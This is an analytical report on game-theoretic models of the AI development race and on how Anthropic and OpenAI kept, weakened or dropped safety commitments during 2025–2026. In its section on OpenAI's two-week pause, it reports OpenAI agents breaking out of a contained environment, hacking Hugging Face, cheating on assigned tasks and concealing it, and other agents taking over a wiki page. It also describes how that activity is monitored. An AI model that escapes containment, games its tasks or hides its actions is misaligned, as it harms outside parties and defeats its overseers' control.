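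The result depends on what a developer gets if it loses to a rival whose model turns out to be safe. Suppose this is worth 40. If both developers keep the measure, each averages 70 when there is no disaster, or 66.5 after allowing for the 5% risk of disaster. If only one developer drops the measure, it averages 56 from winning (70% × 80% × 100) and 11.4 from losing (30% × 95% × 40), or 67.4 in total.

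| The rival's choice | The developer's own choice | Payoff if losing is worth 40 | Payoff if losing is worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps safety | Keep | 66.5 | 76.0 |
| Keeps safety | Cut | 67.4 | 73.1 |
| Cuts safety | Keep | 50.9 | 62.1 |
| Cuts safety | Cut | 56.0 | 64.0 |

If losing is worth 40, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cutting the safety measure, whatever its rival does, but when both cut it they end up with 56 each instead of the 66.5 they would have had by keeping it.

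If losing is worth 60, a developer does best to keep the measure when its rival keeps it and to cut it when its rival does, much like a firm with an incentive to match its rivals' hedging. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. The game takes this form once losing is worth more than about 45. Above about 72, a developer keeps the measure even if its rival cuts it.

A promise to keep a safety measure is much more useful in the assurance game than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, developers who believe that the other will keep the measure gain nothing by dropping it themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma they gain by dropping it even then, so there has to be a penalty for breaking the promise.

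Developers' public statements don't reveal which game they are in. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A developer in either game could sincerely give these answers, because in both games everyone is better off if nobody cuts safety.

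### How much it hurts to lose

The value of losing is also central to the early model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article), which several later papers cite. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

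A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If another team wins safely, each loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". In the two-developer example, losing was worth 40% or 60% of winning, so e would be 0.6 or 0.4.

Suppose no team knows how able anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing gains it e, but only if the AI is safe, so the benefit is se/µ for each unit of safety given up. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal, which gives

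s = µ/(en),

or full safety if µ/(en) is above 1.

With the importance of ability (µ) and the stakes of losing (e) both set to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If e falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety and the risk disappears, while five teams still run a 60% risk. When µ is close to 0, cutting safety is almost the only way to win, so teams take almost no precautions.

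Surprisingly, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 learn their own abilities, and it is also 67% if they learn each other's. A team cuts safety to catch up if it knows it is weak, or to stay ahead if it is strong and knows a rival is close behind.

Adding teams can reduce the danger in this model. When teams know only their own abilities and ability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

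These results depend on the assumption that any safety a team adds slows it down. Armstrong and colleagues also have each team choose only once, so no team can see a rival reducing safety and respond.

### Why firms might race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds limited resources, which each firm divides between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI.

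If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

A firm can be better off building AGI even if it would prefer that nobody did. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 200. If it goes well, the firm that built it gets 100 and the others get nothing. Building AGI is then worth −20 on average to the firm that does it (60% of 100 minus 40% of 200), but if a rival builds it, the firm gets −80 on average. A firm that expects someone to build AGI anyway is therefore 60 better off being the one that does. Dziuda gives the same reason in an article by UChicago Harris (2026),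 the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. UChicago Harris explains that when there are few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer because the firms can increase both safety and speed. Limiting developers' computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are only a few developers. This differs from the case of the airlines that gave up hedging when they ran short of collateral, because an AI firm might spend new money mostly on going faster.

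The result on market size depends on developers dividing a fixed pool of resources, but a new developer often brings its own investors and chips.

### Does a worse disaster make developers more careful?

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that no disaster, however large, would frighten developers into slowing down.

In Tan's model two players are deciding whether to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I, and the AGI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, it creates value V, of which the player that went second gets a share S. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. The two payoffs are:

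- going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- going second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose AGI is 80% likely to be safe, costs 8 to deploy, and gives nothing to the player that deploys second. Going first is better than going second if the AGI is worth more than 10. But if a disaster costs each player 100, deploying has a positive expected value only if the AGI is worth more than 35. Between 10 and 35, players rush to deploy even though they expect to lose from it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If a disaster costs 1,000, the range extends from 10 to 260.

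A player that considers itself the more careful of the two has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI would be 80% safe and its rival's only 75%, going first also reduces the expected harm by 5% of the harm a disaster would do, or by 5 if that harm is 100. It would then go first even for an AGI worth less than 4. The more harm a disaster would do, the more reason this player has to hurry.

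The algebra is right, but it only compares going first with letting the rival go first, and leaves out the possibility that both wait. Tan defends this omission by saying that the race is already under way, so each player should assume the other will accelerate.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, includes that possibility. Two sides choose whether to build or pause, and if both pause, nothing happens. If the rival builds, the best reply is to build too, and the size of the disaster cancels out as it does for Tan. But if the rival pauses, a disaster can happen only if the other side builds, so its size matters. Pausing is then better if the chance of disaster is above W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from a disaster. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and an assurance game above it. If a disaster is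 nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

According to Tan, a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) has a similar result, in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first.

The two-developer example gives another reason to think that the size of a disaster matters. In the prisoner's dilemma, losing is worth 40 and a disaster leaves each developer with 0. If a disaster instead leaves each with −100, a developer whose rival keeps the safety measure earns 61.5 by keeping it too and 51.9 by cutting it. If the rival cuts it, cutting is still slightly better, at 36.0 against 35.4. The prisoner's dilemma has therefore become an assurance game. If a disaster leaves each with −200, each developer keeps the measure whatever its rival does.

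The size of the disaster matters here because a developer that keeps the measure and wins is less likely to cause a disaster. In Tan's basic comparison, the chance of disaster is the same whoever goes first. His result therefore applies best to a developer that thinks a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model anyway.

### Slowing down to the pace of safety research

Real developers can watch each other and change speed over time, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do the same. In the model, the highest safe level of capability rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve, but more slowly than a firm can advance. If the leading firm exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race at full speed, pause, or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as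 the safe level rises.

Suppose a firm's own racing raises its profits by 30% a year, its rival's racing lowers them by 20%, and safety advances at half the speed of racing. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 5%. Assume also that the yearly risk of disaster does not depend on how far the leader is ahead of safety.

If that risk is below 5% a year, both firms race. For them, the extra growth outweighs the risk to their profits. Neither would want an agreement to slow down, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Only outsiders, whose losses the firms ignore, would want them to slow down.

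Between 5% and 15%, the firms are in an assurance game. Both would rather pace, but a firm whose rival always races does best to race too. If it paced alone, its profits would shrink by 5% a year instead of growing by 10%.

Above 15%, it no longer makes sense for both firms to always race. The leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't, because there is no danger until the rival catches up.

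The general limits are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety relative to racing, α is the gain from a firm's own racing and β is the loss from its rival's. If safety advanced at 80% of racing speed, the limits in the example would fall to 2% and 6%. Faster safety research therefore makes cooperation easier, because firms give up less growth by pacing.

Whether the leader pauses also depends on timing. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, because pausing would mean forgoing growth for a long time while remaining exposed to the danger.

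#### Hidden progress

Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's new model becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races can build a lead before its rival finds out and starts racing too. In the example, if firms discount future profits at 12% a year and the risk of disaster is 6% a year, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is at most about 17 months. At a risk of 5.5%, the limit is about 8.5 months.

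Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes the race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it makes the race safer. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams compete only once and can use information only to decide how far to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to punish a rival that speeds up, and the threat of punishment helps prevent a race. Since developers release models repeatedly and watch each other closely, Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic, except perhaps near the end of a race that will have one permanent winner.

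Still, faster detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. If each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, each would prefer to stop second. When detection is very slow, the firms may race until a disaster occurs. When detection is faster, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so a plan for both to stop at once can fail. When detection is faster still, stopping becomes stable again.

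In that model, a firm may also suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that would never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both firms race until disaster, even if neither is that type.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

A developer might go too fast because it wants to beat its rivals or because it ignores the danger it creates for them. Gan (2026) tries to separate these reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and labs that finish earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

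A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by enough. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, which for small risks is about the same as the probability of catastrophe. The reduction that a lab requires is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an earlier finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

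With Gan's numbers, a month's delay lowers a lab's expected payoff by 0.25% because the payoff comes later and by another 2.5% because the lab is less likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75%. But each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, because the rest of the loss falls on its two rivals. It will therefore delay only if a month's wait reduces the danger by about 8.3%, three times that total. If a rule set one pace for all the labs, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough, because the whole danger would be counted and each lab's odds of winning would stay the same.

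| Scenario | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
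| Common rule that may delay takeoff by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not forecasts. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would spend half of their computing power on capabilities. The other motives could not explain such a fast race, so the contest had to account for the rest. The model would give the prize a large role if it were fitted to almost any fast race.

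The share of the added risk that comes from the race for the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the race first eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. If the labs must first count all the danger from their own research, the race accounts for only 39% of the difference. Racing for the prize and ignoring some of the danger each make the other's effect stronger, so there is no single correct way to divide the difference between them. The average of the two percentages is 65% when full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% when it carries a 25% chance.

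In Gan's model, labs cannot choose how much of their computing power goes to safety, which is fixed at 5%. When Gan raises this share to 25% for every lab, the risk in a race falls from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further if the labs did not respond by racing faster. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, will not slow the race.

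The case for delay also depends on AI becoming safer with time. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, a slower takeoff would only expose the world to dangerous models for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

In another scenario Gan considers, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so none can get ahead and all slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use the published findings.

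### When competition raises spending on safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches the opposite result by modelling the businesses that buy AI. It considers one AI provider that sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay more for a safer model. The provider can train the model further on examples of safe behaviour, and the agencies can add training of their own.

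The provider's spending on safety rises with the number of firms that buy the model, because one improvement helps all of them and the provider can charge each one for it. In the version with subscription fees, as long as the firms also do some safety training themselves, the provider trains on about

(mφρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1 − ρ))

examples. Here m is the number of firms, φ is the provider's bargaining power, λ and λₚ are what an example costs the firms and the provider, and ρ is how well the provider's examples carry over to the firms' work. If ρ is one-half, twice as many firms lead the provider to use four times as many examples.

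This does not necessarily make the product safer, because the firms cut their own training as the provider does more. Total training rises only when there are so many firms that the provider does all of it. If the firms pay the provider per use, it also spends less on safety when competition grows fiercer because their products become more alike. The provider may also spend less than would be best for the industry as a whole, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the benefit.

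Within those limits, the result is plausible, and it fits the life insurers that used hedging to win customers. But the provider's customers are the ones competing, while the provider has no rival, and Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction, arguing that fierce competition should make AI companies invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, but that they neglect research on catastrophic ones.

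Competition can also make developers delay a release. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can release an AI system now or test it privately first. A release reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market, but its rival learns from the release because their systems are built in similar ways and tend to have similar faults.

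If the risk is fairly low, both firms may release too early to avoid losing the market. At a higher risk, each may wait for the other to find out whether the technology is safe. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry" because the firms would earn more together if both released at once. At a higher risk still, neither firm would release yet even if they cooperated. When the potential harm to society is large, Choi and colleagues find that society is usually best off if neither firm releases first.

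Their result depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe system, so it does not apply to a model whose weights are public.

### Why the results differ

Tsoy's result is about everyday faults, which customers will pay to avoid, while the race models are mostly about catastrophes. A developer could therefore respond to competition by spending more on reliability and less on tests for dangerous capabilities.

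The race models differ mainly in what one developer can achieve by being careful. If a rival will soon create the same danger anyway, as Anthropic thought might happen with its Mythos model, the situation is close to the one in Tan's model, and restraint achieves little. A developer with a long lead is closer to the position of the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader can prevent the danger for a time by slowing down alone.

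The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model and the labs in Gan's ignore the harm to everyone else. Choi and colleagues' model makes firms liable for part of that harm, and Tan considers liability as a remedy. Suppose a disaster in the two-developer example also costs outsiders 10,000, none of which the developers pay. If both developers cut the safety measure, the expected harm to outsiders rises from 500 to 2,000, but the developers' payoffs are the same as in the original example. Even in the assurance game, they might agree on less safety than outsiders would want.

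The most important unknown may be how much a safety measure slows a developer down. In the example, a developer that cut the measure alone won 70% of the time. Suppose losing is worth 40 and a disaster leaves both developers with 0, as in the original prisoner's dilemma. If cutting alone raised the chance of winning only to 55%, each developer would keep the measure whatever its rival did. If it raised the chance to between about 62% and 68%, they would be in an assurance game, and only above that would they be in a prisoner's dilemma. A measure that slows a six-month project by 11 days, as Anthropic's safety research might, is less likely to create a dilemma than one that delays a release by several months.

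## Which safety measures AI developers have kept, weakened or dropped

A promise to stop training until safeguards are ready could delay a developer by months, so this kind of measure is the most likely to create a dilemma. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. OpenAI made a similar one in 2025, and in August 2026 it paused some of its training for two weeks.

Both promises appeared in the companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks show what changed and when, but they are weaker evidence of why, because a company chooses which reasons to publish.

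### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out "AI Safety Levels", with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to a passage quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, set out what the company would do if a model needed the third level of security and Anthropic could not provide it at once. That level was meant to stop criminals and most other attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic could use a temporary substitute that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no substitute was good enough, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least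 as capable until the security standard was in place.

The promise required Anthropic to pause training only if the necessary security was missing. If the filters against misuse were not ready, Anthropic could keep training but could not release the model without them or an adequate substitute.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and removed the promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

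| Subject | May 2025 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training when the required security is not ready | Pause | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Third-level filters and security | Keep or improve those protections |
| Models that could dramatically speed up AI research | At a minimum, security against theft by states | Research projects on security, and closer monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development; security against states becomes a recommendation for the industry |
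| Public reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards when releasing a model | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic therefore kept the safeguards it already had and added reporting. What it dropped were promises about safeguards it had yet to build.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. First, if Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

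Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless. The second resembles the rule a developer would follow in an assurance game, which is to keep a safety measure if its rivals keep theirs. But that promise can easily fail to apply, because it requires strong evidence about all the competitors. If there are four competitors and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting that evidence about each, it has only a 41% chance of getting it about all four.

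### Why Anthropic withdrew it

In the policy, Anthropic argues that a developer that pauses alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the situation in Tan's model, where a rival will soon create the same danger anyway. But Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". It was withdrawing a promise that it expected to become costly, without having paused and been overtaken by a careless rival.

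In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons that together made the old policy hard to keep:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument that they were safe but did not prove that they were dangerous.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so Anthropic could not count on governments to bind its rivals.
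- One company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels on its own.

The third reason has the most support in the documents. Anthropic reported that it had put the third-level safeguards in place on its own and "at reasonable costs", and that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. Its models were approaching those levels. According to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026), the company decided on 10 February that its newest model could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that this ability was becoming harder to rule out. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

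Anthropic's example of an impossible requirement is less convincing. It cites a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that SL5, the strictest of RAND's security standards, is not currently possible. But even for models that could automate AI research, the new policy recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower. The old policy had left the details of its higher levels largely undefined, so Anthropic could have set a standard that was demanding but achievable. Anthropic said it had considered making compliance easy but rejected this as contrary to the policy's intent.

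Uncertain tests alone do not explain the change either. Anthropic's old policy treated a model as dangerous unless the company could show otherwise. That rule still works when tests are unclear, but the uncertainty makes it more expensive to follow because some models get safeguards they don't need.

Competition probably mattered because it meant Anthropic would lose more by pausing. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Alaska and Southwest blamed the cost of fuel hedges and did not name their rivals. Anthropic had a reason to stress its rivals, since a promise is easier to withdraw if keeping it would make the world less safe than if keeping it would only lose money. The policy and the announcement do not discuss investors or revenue, but this is weak evidence that neither mattered, because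 a company would be unlikely to give them as its reasons.

Nothing in these documents suggests that Anthropic had come to see AI as less dangerous. In the new policy, Anthropic still lists catastrophic risks, including sabotage by AI models, and asks the industry for strong protection against them.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the policy closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, preferred an honest policy to commitments the company would not keep, but feared that other developers would weaken theirs in turn.

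Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, published in early March, that all the developers give in to their incentives. He said Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case because it had always talked so much about safety.

In April, Anthropic responded to readers of the new policy mainly by adding that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations its promises did not cover. This answers the charge that Anthropic had ruled out pausing unilaterally, but it does not restore the promise, because any company is free to pause, and a rival or regulator cannot hold Anthropic to a statement that it would consider doing so.

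Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on whether the promise is judged by the old policy's written terms or by what people expected of it. The terms allowed the board to approve changes as long as the company published them before they took effect, so they permitted replacing the policy. But people who relied on the promise presumably expected it to hold when a pause became expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it before that could happen.

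### Permission to follow a careless rival

A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, although Version 3.0 describes its predecessor as applying regardless of what other developers did. The footnote probably predates OpenAI's better-known similar clause of April 2025, since Anthropic's list of changes for that year does not mention adding it.

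| | Anthropic's footnote | OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A rival has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| Effect on total risk | Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small | No meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm |
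| Lowest level allowed | None stated | More protective than the rival |
| What the company must do | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Acknowledge the change publicly and share information showing that it is still more protective |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the second clause. OpenAI highlighted it when announcing the new version, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it at the time. OpenAI presented the requirement to stay more protective as a way "to avoid a race to the bottom". If every developer had the same clause, none could use it to adopt weaker safeguards than the least careful developer's, but all the others could weaken theirs to nearly that level.

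The more careless the rival is, the further the clause lets OpenAI weaken its own safeguards. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse OpenAI's model, and its filters stop 95% of them. The 950 who fail then try a rival's model, whose filters stop 40%. In total, 620 people succeed, 50 with OpenAI's model and 570 with the rival's. If OpenAI weakens its filters so that they stop only 50%, the total rises to 800, so the clause should forbid the change. But if the rival has no filters, all 1,000 succeed either way, and OpenAI could argue that weakening its filters adds nothing to the risk.

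The calculation assumes that everyone OpenAI blocks will try the rival. If some give up, OpenAI's filters still help even when the rival has none. OpenAI makes this judgement itself, and the commercial benefit of weaker filters gives it a reason to assume people would go elsewhere.

Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary release decisions. An internal group advises the company's leaders on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and it considers, among other factors, the risk that other developers' models already create. OpenAI doesn't have to announce this publicly, so outsiders who watch only for use of the formal clause could miss a case in which a rival's carelessness led OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards.

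Anthropic's 2026 policy handles the same problem through disclosure. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers create similar risks, its risk report must explain the comparison. If that argument is a major part of the justification, the board and the company's trust must approve the report. The policy also says that if a competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

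Developers have copied each other's safety measures before. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one, and some companies later added similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic had hoped for this "race to the top", but the companies may also have been responding to the same government pressure, much as firms in one industry may hedge alike because they face the same risk. The frameworks and filters spread during intense competition, which counts against the idea that rivalry only removes protection.

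Other parts of OpenAI's 2025 revision also loosened some rules, without referring to rivals. OpenAI had previously limited releases to models it rated "medium" risk or lower. The new version drops that rating and allows the release of a model with "High" capabilities once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The practical effect depends on how OpenAI would have rated such a model under the old rules with its safeguards in place. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and left it to other company policies. A lower estimate of the danger and a wish to release models faster could each explain these changes, and the framework does not show which mattered more.

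### OpenAI's two-week pause

OpenAI also promised in its framework that if a model reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model could reach that level, for example, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin) describes the agents as trying to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealing what they did. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

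OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, confirms that the company then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI also paused many other tasks involving Astra until it could move them to more secure systems.

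Accounts differ on the reason for the pause. On its page, OpenAI cites the hack, Astra and rapid progress in its research. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), which called the pause the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety. A September article by Fortune (2026) described the pause as a response to the hack. Timing may partly explain the difference, because OpenAI also describes an earlier, separate stop. Immediately after the hack, it suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet.

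OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra, and continued training and tests that met the new security requirements. Whether this kept the promise depends on whether Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI said only that it might have. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had also expected to update its rules before any model reached that level. In May 2026, it still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The rewrite came after Astra neared the threshold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

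OpenAI reported that the new measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It expanded a monitoring system that looks for signs of unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. That figure covers one measure and only the activity being monitored, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6% of its research computing power.

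The documents best support the explanation that OpenAI paused because of new evidence about the danger. The hack had shown that its existing controls could fail, and the pause followed soon after. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. An AI agent that escapes during training can damage the company's own systems, and a second hack would have hurt its reputation and invited regulation. In this respect the pause is more like maintenance at a nuclear plant, which also protects the plant's owner, than a filter that protects strangers. OpenAI's account may also be incomplete, because Fortune's September article reported evidence that the company had failed to disclose another incident, in which a different group of its agents took over a German wiki page.

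The pause is still evidence against the view that no developer can slow down alone. Martin writes that the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance about the other. Yet OpenAI accepted this delay weeks before the heads of the leading developers called for a slowdown in September. A longer pause would have been stronger evidence, since two weeks may be a small loss compared with a lead of several months. OpenAI has since written of resuming its most advanced training.

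### Limits on military use

While Anthropic was loosening its promise to pause, it kept another safety measure by refusing to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department responded by cutting its use of Anthropic's model, Claude, and labelling the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (early March 2026).

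Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for the government's classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics said the agreement allowed broad military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

Like the owner of a polluting car, the department wanted fewer restrictions and could turn to a competitor, and much of the possible harm would fall on other people. Anthropic's refusal therefore did less to prevent the uses it objected to than it would have if Anthropic had been the only supplier. Companies rarely negotiate a contract like OpenAI's in a few hours, so the talks had presumably begun earlier, and the speed of the announcement does not show that Anthropic's refusal caused the deal.

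Anthropic did not give in, despite government pressure and the loss of a customer. Conviction and concern for its reputation with staff and the public are both plausible explanations. Axios reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the following days. Anthropic could not have been sure of this in advance, and free downloads may be worth much less than government contracts. Still, some customers seem to have rewarded the refusal, as some customers in other industries do when firms avoid harming outsiders.

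The deal promised OpenAI revenue and influence with the government, which are enough to explain why it accepted. OpenAI may also have believed that its own agreement contained adequate limits. Tegmark told Axios that the companies themselves had created the competitive pressure they now complained about, by spending years stalling regulation that would have bound all of them.

The dispute is unlikely to explain the February policy change, even though the two overlapped. The new policy does not mention military use, and dropping the promise to pause would not have given the department what it wanted. Anthropic still took at least one costly measure after dropping the promise, when it restricted access to its Mythos model while it believed it was ahead of other developers. That fits its new policy, which requires the most of Anthropic when it has a lead.

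### Do developers do what their frameworks say?

A framework can constrain a developer only if its wording requires something. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues examined which actions OpenAI's framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and compared the risks it covers with those in a large catalogue compiled at MIT. Their paper's title states their conclusion: *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025).

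The study analyses what OpenAI could do without breaking its policy, not what it did, and the August pause shows that the two can differ. OpenAI had not established that Astra was at the Critical level, so its framework arguably allowed training to continue, but it stopped some training anyway. The framework also leaves room for less caution, since it lets OpenAI's leaders reject the internal safety group's advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

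Anthropic has published a review of its own compliance. Looking back on the first year of its policy, it found four shortcomings:

- It finished a set of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It changed its test of how well models work on their own, although the policy could be read as requiring a policy update first.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they may have understated what it could do.
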